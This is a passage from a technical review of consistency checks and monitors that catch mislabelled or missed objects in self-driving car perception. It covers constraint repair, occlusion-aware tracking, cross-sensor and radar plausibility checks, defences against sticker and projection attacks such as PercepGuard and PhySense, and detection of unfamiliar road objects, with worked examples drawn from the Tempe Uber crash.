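| Train with a penalty | 31.78 | 31.02 | no significant reduction |
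| Train with a penalty, then change the least reliable labels | 31.81 | 31.02 | none |

Changing as few labels as possible to satisfy the constraints made all six detectors slightly worse. One reason may be that the solver has to add an agent to every empty prediction, even if the detector had little evidence for any. In a car, this would replace an "unknown" with an invented label, and flagging the prediction would be safer.

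The weighted repair never lowered a score and never raised one by more than 0.2 points. A detector can therefore go from breaking the rules in nine out of ten predictions to never breaking them, yet be hardly any more accurate. The scores stayed near 30 because almost all the errors remained after the repair, even though the outputs satisfied all 243 requirements.

### From old detectors to newer ones

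The detectors in these studies date from 2022 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. Later research has often used logical requirements to train detectors instead of checking their output on the road. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes one such method that raised mean average precision by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the training data had labels. The method also cut the memory needed for the requirements from over 100 gibibytes to under 25, which makes training possible on an ordinary data-centre processor.

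*ROAD-Waymo* (2024) extends the approach to American roads. Training with its requirements took about 2.75 times as long as training without them. A detector trained only on the Oxford videos lost more than three-quarters of its agent-recognition score when tested on the American data. A detector's error rate in the place where it was trained is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a monitor will need to catch elsewhere.

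More recent detectors are much better on common classes, but not on every class. The detector in *MambaFusion* is far better at detecting cars than construction vehicles, so rules about cars would catch few errors. It would make many errors on construction vehicles, but labeling one a truck would break none of the requirements above.

### Hidden, or lost by the detector

The flicker assertion can flag correct detector output, because a car that passes behind a bus also disappears and comes back. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) presents a tracker designed to explain each disappearance. In every frame, it matches new detections to existing tracks. If a track has no match, the tracker must assign an explanation, such as that the object has left the field of view, the detector missed it, or something else is hiding it.

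The last explanation has conditions. With simpler names than in the original, the rule is:

`possible(hides_behind(A, B)) :- overlaps(A, B), not hidden(A), not hidden(B).`

Object A can be hidden behind object B if their predicted boxes overlap and the program has not inferred that either is already hidden. Among the explanations that satisfy its rules, the program picks the one with the best matches and the fewest unlikely events.

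In one example, a car drives behind a bus at frame 235. The program pauses the car's track, infers that the bus is hiding the car, and resumes the same track when the car reappears at frame 268. While the car is hidden, the program can also estimate where and when it will reappear, and warn the planner if that location is in front of the ego vehicle.

They tested the tracker on KITTI recordings with YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. These are the results for cars, with and without explanations:

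| Tracking error | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks that switched to another object | 1,097 | 165 |
| Interruptions in a track | 1,440 | 490 |
| Missed cars | 11,182 | 10,439 |
| Cars reported where there were none | 785 | 1,311 |

Explanations prevented most of the mix-ups between objects, which matters for label monitoring because every rule about a label over time depends on following one object. But false positives for cars rose by two-thirds, probably because the program keeps predicting a position for a car that the detector has lost, and sometimes the car is no longer there. On a general collection of street videos from 2017, mix-ups rose slightly, from 779 to 800.

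One of Suchan and colleagues' rules would have been harmful in Tempe. It allows a detection to join a track only if both have the same type. This prevents a pedestrian from inheriting a car's history, but it depends on the labels being right. When Uber's software changed the woman's label from "vehicle" to "other", a tracker with this rule would not have connected the two, and her history would have been lost, much as it was in Uber's software. The program could then have attributed the end of the "vehicle" track only to a missed detection or to something hiding her.

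Reasoning about explanations also takes longer as the number of objects in the scene grows. The tracker ran in real time on KITTI video, at about 34 frames a second. In a synthetic test with many overlapping objects, a frame took 31 milliseconds with 10 objects, half a second with 50 and four seconds with 100, which is too slow for a busy crossing.

### Asking another sensor

A second sensor can expose a wrong label that breaks no rule, as the lidar did with the poster of a car in the German parking lot. In that system, Aslam and colleagues compare the class, distance and size that each model reports for an object, and flag differences that exceed limits set by a hazard analysis. They compare only objects inside a "safe zone" around the car, because sensors have different ranges and many mismatches are harmless. The zone grows with speed and braking distance and bends with the steering angle.

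The zone should prevent many false alarms, but it also delays true ones. In the Tempe crash, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits. A zone of about that length would have excluded the woman until roughly 2.3 seconds before impact, leaving almost no room to spare.

The design calls for a majority of independent models to confirm each object, but the test car had only two, one for the camera and one for lidar. When the two disagreed, there was no majority, so the car stopped. Which model was wrong hardly matters for an emergency stop in a parking lot, but it would on a motorway. The test did not include the proposed fallback, a simpler detector that fits boxes and cylinders to lidar points. The poster was also the only object used to test the comparison, so there is no detection or false-alarm rate to report.

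Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, compare a prediction with the raw measurement instead of with a second model. A neural network reads radar data and reports a vehicle's position, size and heading. Their program then works out what echo such a vehicle should produce:

1. It determines which sides of the vehicle face the radar.
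2. For each small patch along those sides, it calculates how many reflections to expect and how strong they should be. Turning wheels return extra reflections because their parts move at different speeds.
3. It compares the expected pattern with the real one by calculating how far one would have to shift to become the other.
4. It rotates the predicted vehicle in steps of one degree, up to ten degrees each way, and keeps the heading with the best match.

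In 1,192 test frames, the share of headings wrong by five degrees or more fell from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the average error fell from 3.5 to 2.8 degrees. A wrong heading leads to a wrong predicted path, so this improvement is useful just before a possible crash.

However, the program adjusts every prediction, even accurate ones. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true heading on a separate set of 7,324 frames, it introduced an average error of 3.35 degrees. Adjusting only headings that match the radar echo poorly might avoid some of this error. The recordings are also limited to one test car indoors, seen by a stationary radar with a range of 25 metres.

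The program assumes that the object is a vehicle and doesn't check the label. In principle, the same comparison could check it, because a pedestrian has no wheels and should return a different echo from a car. This physical test wouldn't depend on the camera, but it would need a good model of the echo from each class.

### Objects missing from the list

When a detector misses an object, the network's internal activity may still contain signs of the error. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this with CenterPoint, the lidar detector that groups pedestrians with traffic cones.

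Their monitor condenses the activity in two of the detector's layers into 1,920 numbers per frame, such as the average and maximum of each channel. A small network takes these numbers from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds and estimates whether the detector has just missed a road user. The test counts only misses up to 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. Road users count as missed if the detector reports nothing of the right class within three metres of them, so some "misses" may be wrong labels.

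By this measure, CenterPoint missed at least one road user in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. The monitor's task was to pick out those frames. Given a random frame with a miss and a random frame without one, the monitor scores the first higher 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The next table shows what this means for the monitor's flags, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

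| Frames with a miss that the monitor caught | Frames without a miss that it flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

A monitor that flagged every frame would be right 15% of the time, so even the best row is a modest improvement. The flag also does not identify which object is missing or where it is. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor alongside other evidence rather than as a standalone alarm.

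Still, it does better than the obvious alternative, a monitor based on the detector's confidence. That monitor did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded and so contain more objects detected with high confidence. Using four frames instead of one raised the result only from 69% to 70%, though it also reduced false alarms somewhat.

### Simple physics and richer common sense

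The physical rules are the most dependable part of this evidence. Three cars cannot occupy the same space, and a solid object doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second. Such rules have few exceptions and need almost no knowledge of the world. Because they use so little knowledge, they mostly check the bounding boxes rather than the labels. If a truck is labelled "bus" in a steady, well-placed box, only the comparison between sensors might catch the error, and only if it includes the class.

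Rules that mention an object's class can catch more wrong labels but have more ways to fail. A learned size range depends on the data behind it, and a rule such as "only pedestrians and cyclists cross" depends on the definition of crossing. ROAD-R's rules about actions are the nearest equivalent in recorded data to Gilpin's table of who can do what. They are stricter, because Gilpin's table allows a vehicle to cross the street, while "car" and "crossing" conflict in ROAD-R. Under ROAD-R's rule, a detector that recognised that the woman in Tempe was crossing would have had to drop the label "vehicle". This works only if the detector judges movement separately from class, and Uber's software derived its predicted path largely from the class.

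Common sense seems to have been most useful for recognising innocent explanations. The rule that a bus can hide a car finds no wrong labels, but it lets a monitor ignore a disappearance that the flicker assertion would flag. Gilpin's example of a mailbox in a hurricane also supplies an innocent explanation, though a much rarer one. A monitor might therefore sensibly use physical rules to raise flags and richer rules to withdraw them. Its designers would have to ensure that it does not accept explanations too easily, since in dense traffic something could nearly always be hiding a missing object.

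### Why a recording can't measure safer driving

Recorded driving data can be used to count a monitor's right and wrong flags, but not the collisions that braking would have prevented or the rear-end collisions that needless braking would have caused. If the car had braked in response to a flag, every later frame would have looked different, but the recording stays the same.

The counts also weight all errors equally, although some matter more than others. A parked car that flickers 80 metres away and a pedestrian who flickers in the ego vehicle's lane each count as one correct flag in the flicker assertion's precision. The corridor in *TRIM* and the safe zone of Aslam and colleagues partly address this by excluding objects that are unlikely to matter, but neither accounts for whether the planner would have acted differently without the error.

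Engineers could find that out from recordings by giving the planner the original list of objects, then a list with the monitor's flags, and comparing the two planned paths. This would filter out errors that leave the path unchanged, such as the tree mistaken for a street lamp. It would also show how often a false alarm leads to hard braking. They would need a simulator or a test track to find out what happens after the paths diverge, including how the driver behind reacts.

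## Attack experiments: consistency checks against deliberate mislabelling

Recorded drives contain only the errors that a detector happened to make. Security researchers alter an object until the detector gives it a label they chose, then test whether a consistency check catches the error. In the best-known attack, from 2018, a few stickers on a stop sign made a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign.

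An attacker will usually pick a label that makes the car do something dangerous. For example, labelling a car on a motorway "person" could make the car behind it brake hard. But stickers change only how an object looks to the network. A stop sign with stickers on it is still octagonal and still stands at a junction, and a car labelled "person" still has the size and speed of a car. A deliberately wrong label therefore tends to conflict with the other evidence.

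Accidental errors tend to conflict less with an object's measured size and movement than deliberate mislabelling does. A detector labels a trailer "truck" because the two look alike, and things that look alike are often similar in size and movement. Accidental errors are probably also more common when an object is distant or half hidden, which makes its measured size and speed less reliable.

### The surroundings of a stop sign

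Stop signs are often near a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a system that learns such patterns from photographs:

1. The detector proposes regions of the image that may contain objects.
2. A second network updates its description of each region with information from the other regions and the whole scene. It also records how much this information changed the description.
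3. For each class, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) learns what these descriptions and records normally look like.
4. When the detector labels a region, the autoencoder for that label tries to rebuild the region's data. If the result is poor, the system flags the region.

The experiment tested the system on 1,000 altered stop signs in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs rather than driving video. The last column shows results for autoencoders that did not receive the record of how context changed each region.

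| Clean regions flagged | Altered signs caught | Caught without the context record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

The context record helps most when false alarms have to be rare, as they do in a car. However, a sign counts as detected if the system flags any of its regions, whereas the false-alarm rate is calculated per region. If an image had 100 clean regions, even a rate of 0.1% would mean one false alarm every ten images on average.

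A simpler system that used only statistics about which objects appear together, the closest to a commonsense rule, was not much better than guessing. Given a random altered object and a random clean one from COCO, it ranked the altered one as more suspicious only 55% to 61% of the time, compared with 96% to 99% for the full system. The region descriptions alone scored 90% to 97%, though they also contain some information about the surroundings. The full system therefore detects altered images well, but it can't give a reason such as "speed limit signs don't stand at crossings".

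A wrong label can also make the system flag a neighbouring label that is correct. In one photograph, it flagged a person because a horse was mislabelled, although Li and colleagues found that this rarely happened.

### The shape of a stop sign

A system can also check a sign's label against facts about the sign itself. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combines a sign classifier with simpler models that recognise a sign's colour, shape and content. The system, KEMLP, uses rules about what a stop sign must have, such as eight sides, and rules about what is enough to identify one, such as the word "STOP".

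Each possible answer earns points if it agrees with the classifier, and more points for every rule it doesn't break. KEMLP learns these point values from examples. Suppose agreement with the classifier is worth 1 point and each unbroken rule is worth 2. Suppose also that the classifier has misread an altered stop sign, but the other models have correctly found eight sides and the word "STOP".

| Evidence | Points for "stop sign" | Points for "not a stop sign" |
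|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer: not a stop sign | 0 | 1 |
| Rule: a stop sign has eight sides | 2 | 2 |
| Rule: a sign that reads "STOP" is a stop sign | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The probability of "stop sign" is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e³), or about 73%. Only the word restores the right label. The eight sides make no difference, because an octagonal sign that isn't a stop sign breaks no rule. Most commonsense constraints are like the rule about eight sides. A height limit for pedestrians, for example, can count against the label "pedestrian" without establishing what the object is.

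On altered stop signs, the classifier alone was right 5% of the time and KEMLP was right 87.5% of the time. All the accuracies published for this test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only 40 signs and the number read correctly rose from 2 to 35. A classifier retrained on partly covered signs reached 90% without any rules, though it misread 5% of the unaltered signs.

In a wider test with 12 types of sign, the rules reduced accuracy on unaltered signs from 99.4% to 98.3%, nearly tripling the error rate. The weights depend on how common the designer expects attacks to be, so a car that rarely meets one would probably need different weights. However, Gürel and colleagues report better accuracy on images with natural corruptions, which are closer to the conditions that cause accidental errors.

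### A "person" that moves like a car

A check can compare a moving object's label with its motion. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which passes a tracked object's bounding boxes to a small neural network. The network receives each box's position, height and width, but not the image. It outputs the class that best fits the sequence, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if that class differs from the detector's label.

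Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h). Another car is 20 metres ahead, moving at 12 metres per second, and the detector labels it "person". The height of a box in pixels is roughly the object's height times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by the object's distance from the camera. The table uses a focal length of 1,000 pixels and compares the reported box with the box for a real person walking ahead at 1.4 metres per second.

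| Time | Distance to a real person | Person's box, width × height | Distance to the car | Reported box, width × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m | 30 × 85 | 20.0 m | 90 × 75 |
| 0.4 s | 15.0 m | 40 × 114 | 19.2 m | 94 × 78 |
| 0.8 s | 9.9 m | 60 × 171 | 18.4 m | 98 × 82 |

A real person's box would double in height in 0.8 seconds. The reported box grows by only 9% and is wider than it is tall, so its shape and growth both fit a car. PercepGuard learns this kind of difference from recorded tracks rather than calculating it this way.

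Motion adds information that a single image lacks. A "person" in the middle of the image could be someone crossing while the car waits, or a mislabelled car ahead. Man and colleagues point out that a context check on single frames can't distinguish these cases.

PercepGuard was tested on BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, with the images of cars altered so that the detector labelled them "person". It caught more than 99% of the mislabelled cars. It also flagged 5% of correctly labelled tracks, and 8% in the CARLA driving simulator.

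It needed about five frames to reach this accuracy. Man and colleagues equate this with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but the BDD100K videos have only five frames a second, so five frames span 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, the real person's box in the example would grow by only about 9% over five frames. That leaves much less motion to judge, so accuracy may be lower.

In road tests, the researchers displayed images on a screen mounted on the vehicle ahead or projected them onto it. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In both misses, the two vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, slow enough that a pedestrian could also have stayed the same distance ahead. The road tests did not measure false alarms.

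Some of these attacks used ordinary pictures of people, which the detector labelled "person" in about 60% of trials. An advertisement on the back of a bus could cause the same error without any attacker.

### Size, texture, behaviour and interaction

PercepGuard depends entirely on the boxes, which the detector may also get wrong. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, use four kinds of evidence:

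- Size. PhySense estimates the object's dimensions in three dimensions and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how well they fit each class.
- Texture. It samples eight small areas of the object's surface, since cloth and metal look different close up.
- Behaviour. A neural network recognises actions such as turning, after training on 13,857 annotated examples.
- Interaction. Rules describe 25 ways in which road users respond to each other, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist. A driver behind a mislabelled car still keeps a safe distance from it, and this is evidence of what it really is.

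PhySense then chooses the combination of labels for the whole scene that best fits all this evidence and flags any object whose label differs from the detector's.

In tests on nuScenes, KITTI and CARLA, PhySense caught over 99% of the deliberate errors and restored the right label in at least 98% of cases. It flagged about 5% of correct labels on nuScenes and CARLA, and none on KITTI. The published results are not entirely consistent. On nuScenes, PhySense restored the right label to 98% of mislabelled objects, but the reported share still mislabelled is over 5%.

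When the researchers removed one kind of evidence at a time, size mattered most. The share of labels restored fell from 98% to 70% without size, 83% without behaviour, 87% without texture and 89% without interaction. This is encouraging for simple commonsense rules, because a size rule is among the easiest to write and explain.

### Retests and successors

The PhySense team retested PercepGuard, an earlier check. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) presents a newer check and includes a retest of PhySense on nuScenes.

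| Check and measure | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, deliberate errors caught | over 99% | 95.9% |
| PercepGuard, correct labels flagged | 5% | 23.3% |
| PhySense, right labels restored | 98% | 86.5% |

These retests are not neutral, since the testers were presenting rival designs, and the attacks and data also differed from the original tests. Still, the early figures now look like best cases. Some of PercepGuard's errors in the retest occurred when the detector lost an object for a few frames. The object then seemed to jump, and PercepGuard treated the jump as high speed, so it classified some cyclists as vehicles. This could also occur in ordinary driving, since flicker errors in recorded data show that detectors lose objects even when nobody is attacking them.

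The 2026 check calculates one set of class probabilities from an object's appearance and another from its motion, then measures how far apart they are. If L is the set based on looks and M the set based on motion, the conflict score is:

E = Σ M × ln(M ÷ L) + Σ L × ln(L ÷ M)

Both sums run over all classes. Suppose the only classes are "person" and "car", and the object's looks give a 90% probability of "person". If its motion gives 80%, E is about 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so the check keeps the label based on looks. If its motion gives only 20%, E is about 2.5, and the check replaces the label with "car".

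In the same test, this check restored 92.1% of the correct labels and took 19 milliseconds, while PhySense restored 86.5% and took 42. The researchers chose the threshold to keep false alarms below 5% in ordinary driving. Hard braking can cause a false alarm by briefly pushing a correctly labelled vehicle's score over the threshold, at the moment when the car behind most needs the correct label.

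Other recent checks compare different pairs of evidence. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an object's parts fit the detector's and tracker's outputs. This resembles the rule about arms, legs, torso and head that Salay and Czarnecki thought would be hard to apply. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a detector's boxes with a second model's outlines of the same objects. *AD²* (2026) describes a network that learns how images from overlapping cameras and successive moments normally agree.

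A language model can also look for conflicts. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a model with access to seven frames identified the conflict when the label of the car ahead changed to "stop sign". *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) applies the comparison of class with motion to shipping and evaluates it on disguised uncrewed vessels.

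In tests of the 2026 design, the share of labels restored fell from 92% to as low as 72% when the attacker planned for the consistency check.

### Combining checks against an attacker

Adding checks should make an attack harder, and Gürel and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose a classifier is always right on ordinary signs and always wrong on altered ones. KEMLP adds n rules about what a stop sign must have and n about what is enough to identify one. Each rule's model gives a signal with probability α when it should and ε when it shouldn't. If stop signs and other signs are equally common, the combined accuracy is at least:

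1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, one rule of each kind guarantees only 51% accuracy, but five of each guarantee 97%. So several fairly weak checks together can protect a classifier that fails completely under attack.

The proof assumes that the checks make independent errors. This is doubtful if they all use the same camera image, because glare or a large sticker could affect the shape, colour and text models together. PercepGuard's boxes and PhySense's sizes also come from the camera. The car's own speed comes from a different sensor, so a picture on the vehicle ahead can't change it. Man and colleagues found that adding the car's speed and the object's relative speed made PercepGuard more robust to attackers who planned for it.

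However, more inputs do not always help. Man and colleagues also trained PercepGuard's network on the region descriptions from Li and colleagues' system, and the network classified 97% of clean tracks correctly. When they added the record of how context had changed each description, accuracy fell below 40%.

Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, as it does with accidental errors. The misses are a bigger problem under attack, because an attacker needs to defeat only one of the checks. The car could instead respond mildly to a single flag, such as by leaving a larger gap, and brake hard only if other evidence supports the flag. Man and colleagues likewise recommend that PercepGuard send the planner a warning, not an instruction to ignore the object.

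### What carries over to accidental errors

A check that uses only labels and tracks works the same way whether an attacker's sticker or an ordinary software error caused the wrong label. PercepGuard's success in detecting cars labelled "person" is therefore relevant to the car in the Lyft data that the software labelled a pedestrian without any attack. PercepGuard would probably have been less useful in Tempe, because it needs several frames of one continuous track, which Uber's software did not reliably keep.

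The detection rates carry over less well to ordinary detector errors, because attackers and experimenters choose dramatic errors such as a car labelled "person". Most of PhySense's remaining mistakes were confusions between cars and trucks. Man and colleagues argue that an attack detector can treat cars, buses and trucks as one group, since they move in similar ways. This grouping is reasonable for security, but it excludes many confusions that real detectors make, such as a trailer labelled "truck".

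The false-alarm rates are more useful, because most of them were measured on correctly labelled objects in ordinary driving. In the Tokyo system, 320 of every 10,000 labels were wrong. If PercepGuard caught 99% of those errors and flagged 5% of the correct labels, it would raise about 317 correct flags and 484 false alarms, for a precision of 40%. If it caught only half of the errors, because many were between similar classes, precision would fall to 25%. Adding speed data would not necessarily help, since the false-alarm rate in CARLA stayed at about 8% with it.

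None of these experiments measured how many of a detector's own wrong labels a check catches. PhySense came close, because it ran a detector on thousands of nuScenes and KITTI sequences. But it kept only objects that the detector had labelled correctly before the attack, since the detector's ordinary mistakes were outside its scope. Running PhySense on the sequences excluded because the detector mislabelled the object would provide the missing figure without any new driving.

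## Tests with unknown and ambiguous objects

In the attack experiments, every object had a correct label in the detector's label set. On real roads, a detector also encounters objects that have no correct label in its set and objects that have more than one.

### No class, several classes or no answer

A detector may confidently mislabel an object of a kind it was never trained to recognize. In one test in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), a neural network labelled a chair "other-vehicle" with high certainty.

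A person pushing a bicycle is a different problem. The detector may recognize both pedestrians and bicycles well, but the object is ambiguous because the right label depends on the class definitions.

Sometimes a detector leaves an object unnamed, as Uber's software did with the label "other". The object may be ordinary, such as a distant car that returns only a few lidar points, and a closer look would help identify it. If the detector has no class for the object, as with a chair, adding one would help. Neither remedy would settle what to call a person with a bicycle.

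These cases can overlap. The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and the software declined to name her at several moments.

### Did the Tempe labels contradict each other?

In the Tempe simulation, Gilpin's vision monitor received the labels "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object" for one location and flagged them as unreasonable. Gilpin argues that "it is not possible to perceive three different objects in the same location". The labels contradict each other only if no single class of object fits all three.

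| Label | Classes still possible |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | vehicle |
| Bicycle | bicycle |
| Unknown, meaning "not yet identified" | vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or anything else |
| Unknown, meaning "none of the known classes" | anything else |

Two labels conflict if no class is consistent with both. If "unknown" means "not yet identified", it can't conflict with any label, because it leaves every class possible. A driver who can't make out a shape and then recognises a bicycle hasn't contradicted herself. If "unknown" means "none of the known classes", it conflicts with both of the other labels.

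The first meaning fits Uber's software better. NTSB investigators describe "other" as indicating an unknown object, whose general direction of travel would also have been unknown. But the software then predicted that such an object would stay where it was. That prediction is a better target for criticism than the label, because it was definite and false, and the software made it without knowing the object's class.

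Without "unknown", the verdict depends on whether "vehicle" and "bicycle" conflict. In everyday language a bicycle is a kind of vehicle, so common sense alone doesn't make these labels incompatible. They conflict because Uber's label set treated them as separate classes. The difference mattered little for the predicted path, since the software could expect either one to follow its lane. The harm came from changing the label, which discarded the tracking history.

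A better system than Uber's might have alternated between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" for someone pushing a bicycle. Both labels are correct if a label only has to name something inside the box. If each box must have exactly one class, the labels conflict and neither describes the whole object. The exact meaning of the class also matters, and the investigators call it "bicyclists" when they describe the software but "bicycle" in the log. A person can't be a pedestrian and a bicyclist at the same instant, but riders dismount, so both labels can be correct a few seconds apart.

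The best defence of Gilpin's verdict is that a classifier that changes its answer several times in about a second provides little information about the object's class, even if no two answers conflict. That instability is a reason for caution. Gilpin describes the vision system as confused rather than corrupted. Her advice to discount its labels but keep the detection would have been sensible in Tempe, though "unreasonable" is a misleading name for such labels.

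Uber's log complicates this defence because every label after the first came from lidar, whereas in Gilpin's simulation the vision system was confused and the lidar was reliable. A synthesizer that discounted the entire confused subsystem would have discounted the lidar, which in the simulation supplied the evidence for avoiding the woman. The monitor therefore has to separate an object's label from its position and speed, even when both come from the same sensor.

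### One track, four treatments

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h). A person pushing a bicycle is 70 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left of the middle of the car's lane, walking toward the lane at 1.4 metres per second. In five seconds, the car would travel 70 metres and the person would walk 7, so they would probably collide. The detector assigns a probability of 45% to "cyclist", 35% to "pedestrian", 15% to "vehicle" and 5% to "other", and the most likely label keeps changing.

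If the car immediately starts slowing at a gentle 1 metre per second squared, it will still be 12.5 metres short of the person's path after five seconds. The planner can therefore work without an exact label for the object, as long as it gets an early reason to slow down.

One option is to reject the label. The planner then no longer predicts that the object will follow the lane as a cyclist would, and its new prediction depends on its default for unlabelled objects. If the default is that they keep their current velocity, the planner predicts the crossing and slows down. If the default is that they stand still, as in Uber's software, the planner predicts that the person will stay 6 metres to the left, and drives on. Even with a good default, the planner loses useful information about the class, such as that a pedestrian may stop or turn back.

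The monitor could instead report a broader class. The probabilities add up to 80% for "pedestrian or cyclist" and 95% for "road user". "Moving solid object" is certain if the detection is real. If the designer requires 75% certainty, the monitor reports "pedestrian or cyclist", and the planner leaves a wide gap and prepares for a sudden change of direction. At 90%, it reports "road user", which still implies that the object can move by itself. At 99%, it reports only "moving solid object", and the planner has little more than the measured position and velocity.

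Broader labels are particularly helpful for unfamiliar animals. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (2025) gives the example of a car that recognises a deer as an "unknown animal", so it can expect movement and wait. But someone has to choose how readily the system falls back on a broader label. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) criticises many existing methods for needing a manual setting that trades accuracy on known classes against accuracy on unknown ones.

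A third treatment keeps a set of possible labels, here "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "vehicle". The planner predicts a path for each, and the 35% chance of a pedestrian crossing is more than enough reason to slow down. Autoware's messages can already hold several labels with probabilities. The set retains details that a broader class leaves out, but it takes more computing. Ten objects with three possible labels each have 59,049 combinations if the planner considers them jointly. A planner that allows for every unlikely label may also drive very slowly in a busy street. The set cannot include the correct label for a chair, because "chair" is not one of the trained labels.

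Finally, the planner can ignore labels and avoid anything solid. It slows down for the person because of their position and velocity, and would do the same for a chair sliding across the road. *LOC* (2025), which predicts which parts of the space around a car are occupied, argues that detecting unknown classes matters more in driving than naming objects in detail. But a planner without labels can't distinguish a pedestrian waiting at the kerb from a post of the same size, and only the pedestrian might step into the road.

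Now suppose the object is a plastic bag blowing across the road at the same speed.

| Treatment | What the planner gains | What it loses | Response to the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the label | no false expectation from a wrong class | all knowledge about the class | slows if it assumes constant velocity |
| Back off to a broader class | a description that is more likely to be true | a precise prediction of speed and path | slows if the class is "moving solid object" |
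| Keep a set of labels | a predicted path for each possibility | computing time, and speed in busy streets | slows if the set includes "pedestrian" |
| Avoid anything solid | protection from objects of no trained class | warning of what a stationary person may do | slows whenever the bag looks solid |

Gilpin suggests that a car should stop for large objects it can't identify and ignore moving transparent objects, such as plastic bags. She considers smaller objects usually harmless, but points out that nails and potholes can puncture a tyre. A size limit would prevent some needless braking, but it can't distinguish a bag from a brick, and the car can't ignore an object for being a bag if it hasn't identified it.

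According to Gilpin, many manufacturers have responded to uncomfortable stopping and starting by ignoring objects detected with low confidence. This makes the ride smoother but may discard real objects that the detector doesn't recognise. Slowing early and gently seems better. In the example, the car would slow from 50 to about 32 km/h over five seconds, which is annoying if the object is only a bag but much less dangerous than a sudden stop. A planner could also combine the treatments by using a set of labels to predict paths while still avoiding any solid object that none of the labels fits.

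### How researchers choose unfamiliar objects

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year between 2011 and 2014, according to an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate cited by Nekrasov and colleagues. But unfamiliar objects are rare in any one recording. After several hours of driving on public roads, the team had only two usable sequences with such objects, so they staged another 68.

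The researchers examined the labels in two common training datasets, then chose objects that appeared in neither, such as a surfboard and a computer monitor. On a quiet road, two people watched for traffic, one placed the objects and one drove past at no more than 50 km/h, recording with a lidar and eight cameras. Most of the objects were less than a metre tall and returned fewer than 50 lidar points on average.

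For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) also staged some objects and recorded others they came across, but they included night, rain and snow. Their objects include ladders, clothes racks, backpacks, shopping carts and garbage bags. They count an object as unknown if it is outside the 19 trained classes and lies on or right beside the surface where vehicles drive. A bin therefore counts as unknown in the road but not on the far side of the pavement. This is a reasonable definition of a hazard, but it weakens the test of how networks handle unfamiliar objects. Part of the training data comes from a dataset in which bins commonly appear without a class of their own, so a network may have been trained on many images of bins before the test.

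A cheaper method is to insert computer-made objects into real lidar scans. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) did this in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*. They excluded any object that overlapped with the training classes and placed the rest at random on flat surfaces. They then removed the points that each new object would hide, arranged its own points along the lidar's beams and calculated how brightly its material would reflect. Yan and colleagues argue that insertion can't fully reproduce real reflections, noise and obstruction. This is a milder version of the problem with Gilpin's scrambled labels, because the object is artificial but the mistakes come from the network.

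### How many objects the methods find

Nekrasov and colleagues tested five methods on lidar data, counting an object as found if the predicted points overlapped sufficiently with the object's actual points. The methods found between 2% and 26% of the objects. The one that found 26% flags points for which the network's highest class score is low, and its published scores imply about 90 false objects for every real one. A method based on disagreement among three networks found 17%, with about 12 false objects for every real one.

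Methods that rely on the network's uncertainty had low recall because the network often gave large unfamiliar objects labels such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle" with high confidence.

Later methods do better. Mosco and colleagues train a network, LIDO, to give points of the same class similar internal features, and store a typical set of features for each class. A new point gets a high anomaly score if its features are far from every stored set and the network is unsure of its class. This score makes up half of the total, and a score from another part of the network makes up the other half. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents REL, which trains with artificial anomalies. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) extends LIDO with images from eight cameras.

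The next table gives results on the 19 validation sequences of the STU dataset. The third column is the share of normal points that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous points. Average precision is higher when the points a method ranks as most suspicious are anomalous.

| Method | Sensors | Normal points flagged | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three networks | lidar | 37% | 7% |
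| LIDO | lidar | 35% | 28% |
| REL | lidar | 12% | 11% |
| ReinSeg | lidar and cameras | 11% | 36% |

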